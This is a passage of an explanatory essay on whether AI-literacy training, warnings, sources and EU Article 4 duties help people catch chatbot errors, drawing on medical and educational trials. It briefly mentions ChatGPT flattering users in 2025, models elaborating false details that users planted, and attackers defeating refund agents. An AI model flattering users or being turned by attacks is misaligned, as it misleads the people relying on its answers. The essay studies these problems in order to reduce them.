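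No published experiment appears to have compared good documentation with default safeguards, but one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask developers at small companies to build the same refund agent and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would get optional safeguards with minimal instructions, the second would also get good documentation, the third would get safeguards switched on by default, and the fourth would get both good documentation and default safeguards. The researchers would then attack every agent and count how many honest customers each one wrongly refused. Each group would need about 200 agents to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the share of agents that an attacker can defeat fell from 20% to 10%.

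The researchers should also change the task halfway through, for example by asking for larger refunds or asking to connect a new database. If the group with defaults alone did as well as the group with both, documents would matter mainly to the platforms. If its members switched off safeguards that got in their way, or kept settings that no longer suited the task, the shop would need an explanation too. HubSpot and its competitors could provide some evidence sooner by publishing how many customers turn approval off and how often those customers' agents go wrong.

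## What users know and how it affects safe use

Even if HubSpot sets sensible defaults, an employee at the furniture shop still has to judge whether each refund the agent proposes is right. People who ask a chatbot for advice at home have to judge its answers alone. Many researchers expect people who understand language models to judge their output better. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), for example, argues that AI-literate students use AI as much as others but check and question more of its output.

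User competence combines three skills. The first is knowing how models work, for instance that they predict text and can state falsehoods fluently. The second is judging whether a particular answer is right. The third is asking well, by giving the model the facts it needs and following up on poor replies. A person can have one skill without the others. An engineer may know how a model generates text but be unable to judge its advice about chest pain, which a nurse may be able to assess without knowing how the model works.

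Short lessons can improve how people phrase their questions to a model and tend to make people more cautious, but it is much less certain that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Help with a particular answer, such as a source or a second opinion, has worked somewhat better.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a trial of members of the public using language models for medical advice. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest study of its kind. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants had to identify possible causes of the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family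 doctor or going to hospital.

404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group without a language model. The control group could search the internet, consult the National Health Service website or rely on their own experience.

The models did well on the scenarios by themselves. But people using them identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. The control group did at least as well. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) adds that the chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying conditions.

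Bean and colleagues found three problems in the conversations. Users often did not know which details to give, small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers, and the models mixed good and bad information that users struggled to tell apart. Users asked poorly when they left out details and judged poorly when they missed the good advice in a mixed reply. But the sensitivity to wording is mainly a flaw in the models, since patients cannot be expected to know which of two similar questions will get the better answer.

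A simple calculation shows how these problems can waste a model's knowledge. Suppose that a user supplies the important details in 70% of cases, that the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and that the user picks it out of the reply half the time. If all three steps must succeed, the user ends up with the right condition in

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.33,

or about a third of cases. These figures are invented. With them, a perfect model would raise the result only to 35%. Users who supplied the details 90% of the time would reach 43%, and users who recognised the right condition 80% of the time would reach 53%.

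All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The trial compared chatbots with other sources of information and did not test training for users, so we need other experiments to find out whether users can learn to do better.

### Lessons in asking

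In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models work and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised writing questions and checking replies. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, but the pupils were not told that half of these suggestions left out important information.

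The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

The results are encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. The test came only two days after the workshop, so pupils may since have forgotten what they learned.

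Asking well also means not giving the model false information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who wrote 300 medical cases that each contained one false detail, such as an invented laboratory result. Six models accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 66% of replies on average. Instructions designed to prevent this reduced the rate to 44%. A user who knew to add such instructions would avoid about a third of these errors, but a developer could add them for every user.

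### Lessons in caution

A lesson can make people trust AI less without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. One text gave only a general introduction. The other also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. Students spent about four minutes reading this longer explanation. All the students then worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

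| | Full text | Introduction only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The difference in accepting wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, but the increase in rejecting correct ones was statistically significant. Since half of the recommendations were correct, the students who read the full text made slightly fewer right choices overall. The trial had so few students that it probably could not have detected a reduction in overreliance smaller than about 25 percentage points, so the lesson may still have reduced overreliance.

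Doubting a wrong answer was also often not enough to find the right one. Students rejected ChatGPT's wrong recommendations 69 times, but then found the right answer themselves only 22 times. Users who cannot solve the problem themselves need another source of help, such as a teacher or a reliable reference.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. In one, a five-minute text also led people to reject good advice less often. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a fluent chatbot more.

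A lesson may work better when it teaches people which questions to avoid. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants rated how likely they were to use ChatGPT in higher-risk health situations on a scale from 1 to 5. The animation group averaged 2.4, the images group 2.7 and the control group 3.1. The lessons made no difference in lower-risk situations.

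This caution was more useful than the students' because it depended on the risk. It is also easier to learn, because a person usually knows that a question is about chest pain before asking it but may have no way to tell whether the answer is correct. However, Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and somebody who is worried and cannot get a doctor's appointment may ask ChatGPT anyway.

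Many studies of AI literacy rely on self-reports. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, participants who played the part of a model in training averaged 55.2 on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in the control group. That is a clear improvement, but it may not mean they would use a chatbot more safely. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' own accounts of how they regarded and used AI did not reliably predict what they did with a chatbot.

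### Knowledge and overconfidence

People who say they know a lot about AI may even be worse at judging how well they do with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and then asked how many they thought they had answered correctly. All 246 participants in the first study used ChatGPT. The second study had 452 participants, 207 of whom worked without AI.

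| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT helped people answer more questions correctly, but they still overestimated their scores. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, they did so by about as much with ChatGPT as without it, even though accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

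Participants who used ChatGPT also rated their own AI literacy. In both studies, those who claimed more technical understanding scored about the same as everyone else but overestimated their scores by more. The correlation between claimed understanding and overestimation was about 0.2, so claimed understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the second study, the confidence of those who claimed more understanding was also a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

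This evidence is limited because a questionnaire measures what people think they know. People who overrate their own logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI, which could produce the correlation even if real knowledge did no harm. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Older evidence, also based on self-assessed knowledge, suggests the opposite relationship. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than "extremely familiar" ones to choose a treatment that matched an AI system's recommendation.

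Fernandes and colleagues also did not measure overreliance directly. In the first study, 145 of the 246 participants described trusting ChatGPT heavily, often copying in the questions and taking its answers without much thought. ChatGPT averaged 13.7 by itself, slightly more than the people using it, so someone who copied every answer would have done about as well as the average participant. However, they would not have known which answers were wrong.

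### What happens to trained doctors

Doctors know more medicine than most chatbot users, so they should be better at judging a medical answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model's help. With the model's help, the share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of about 87 answers. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, so the physicians must have changed about 110 answers from wrong to right and about 23 from right to wrong.

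The physicians could have gained even more. When they were wrong at first and the model was right, they adopted its advice 64% of the time, so they passed over correct advice roughly 60 times. A course that only made them more sceptical might have prevented some of the 23 harmful changes, but it might also have led them to miss more corrections.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by bad advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

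The physicians who received only accurate recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. All the physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost even more, but flawed recommendations were clearly still a serious problem for trained ones.

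### Warnings, sources and second opinions

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to give but, like a lesson in caution, may not help users judge the advice they receive. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system, and the researchers gradually made the advice worse. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

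Suppose a model gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong. A general warning applies equally to all 100, so it doesn't help the user tell which 20 to doubt. Now suppose the model marks 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones as uncertain. Then 60% of the 20 marked answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the 80 unmarked ones. A user who checks only the marked answers will check a fifth of the total and can catch 12 of the 20 errors.

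Expressions of uncertainty are therefore useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. They must also concern something the user needs to know, as Liao and Vaughan's experiment with programmers showed. Researchers have compared wording such as "I'm not sure" with impersonal expressions of doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists such experiments alongside tests of warnings, explanations and training. These studies measure different things, from how much people say they rely on AI to whether they accept a wrong prediction, so it is hard to say which method works best.

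Sources seem to help users judge a model's answers more than explanations do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people were given difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictitious model. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A source lets readers check an answer against something outside the model, while a fluent explanation may only repeat the error in more detail.

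Showing users how reliable a model's answers are also helped in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 13.9 points). Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the lights, the separate effect of each is unknown.

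The lights may also work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. If all three raters make the same error as ChatGPT, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

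Giving people a reason to be careful helps a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers chose a model because it usually got the questions wrong. People without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9%. Paying participants for accuracy raised the score with AI only to 16%. Participants may have trusted the model because they were used to better ones, but lack of effort did not fully explain their mistakes.

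No method has worked reliably across tasks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested several, warns that an intervention that reduces overreliance can also make people ignore good advice. Researchers should therefore report both kinds of error, as Puppart and Aru did, because if they report only overreliance, a warning that scares everyone away from a useful model will look like a success.

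### The European duty to train staff

From February 2, 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operated AI on their behalf, such as contractors (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*). The measures had to take account of people's existing knowledge, how the organisation would use the system and whom it would affect. The furniture shop therefore had to prepare the employee who approves refunds, but Article 4 did not require either the shop or OpenAI to teach its customers.

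The law set no curriculum or minimum number of hours. AISO Learn notes that supervision and enforcement would begin only in August 2026. By then, lawmakers had softened the duty. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that a November 2025 proposal would have replaced it with encouragement. In amendments adopted in March 2026, the European Parliament preferred to keep an explicit obligation on companies, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final compromise took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

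Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The new text also requires the European Commission and national governments to help, and the Commission must publish practical examples. A regulator could have asked under the old wording whether the shop's employee knew enough, but the test is now whether the shop did something to help the employee learn.

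In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union lawmakers explained why they had relaxed the original duty. They argued that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and that data showed it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. In that passage, they cited no evidence on whether the original duty had changed how staff used AI. The burden on smaller companies is a fair concern, but the stricter wording had lasted less than 18 months, and authorities had never had the chance to enforce it.

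*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law does not require organisations to have standardised training, certificates or a dedicated AI officer. The regulator recommends that they record the type, content and length of their training and who took part, and that they regularly check whether the training has met its goals. It warns that an organisation may have breached its duty of care if untrained staff cause harm.

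Attendance records can show that an organisation complied, but not that its staff catch more mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, would have had excellent attendance records. Article 4 applied to every organisation from the same day, so its effect will also be hard to separate from other changes, such as better models. A large employer could learn more by training a randomly chosen half of its staff first, then giving everyone the same practice cases, some with planted errors. It could compare the two groups' results before training the rest.

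### Who should prevent the mistakes

Stressing users' skill can give developers an excuse. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the company says users should have known to check it, the company is leaving the problem to the people least able to fix it. The medical trial supports this objection, since the developers could have trained the models to ask for missing details and to answer similar questions consistently. Developers can also act on a much larger scale, because an improvement to a model reaches all its users at once. A two-hour workshop for a million people would take two million hours, about what 1,000 full-time employees work in a year, and would need repeating as models changed.

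Safe use depends partly on knowledge that only the user has. For example, only a patient knows when their headache started, and only a shop knows its refund policy. A developer can get the model to ask for such details, but cannot supply them or know how much depends on them. Users also notice faults that the developer's tests missed, as they did in 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter them.

Good user education depends on what developers disclose, so it need not mean asking less of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) supports educating users, but notes that ordinary people don't know what a score of 85% on a standard test means for them. It suggests simpler summaries of the performance they can expect. A patient would learn more from knowing that people who consulted a model identified the right condition about a third of the time than from the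 model's score on a medical exam.

The objection is strongest when a company treats users' caution as a safeguard without testing it. The joint statement of 2022 recommended giving customers safety advice for particular uses, but such advice protects people only if they act on it. A developer that relies on users to catch errors should test ordinary people on a set of answers, some of them wrong, and publish how many errors they caught and how many correct answers they rejected. Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the medical trial, wants AI systems in healthcare to be tested rigorously with real users, as new medicines are.
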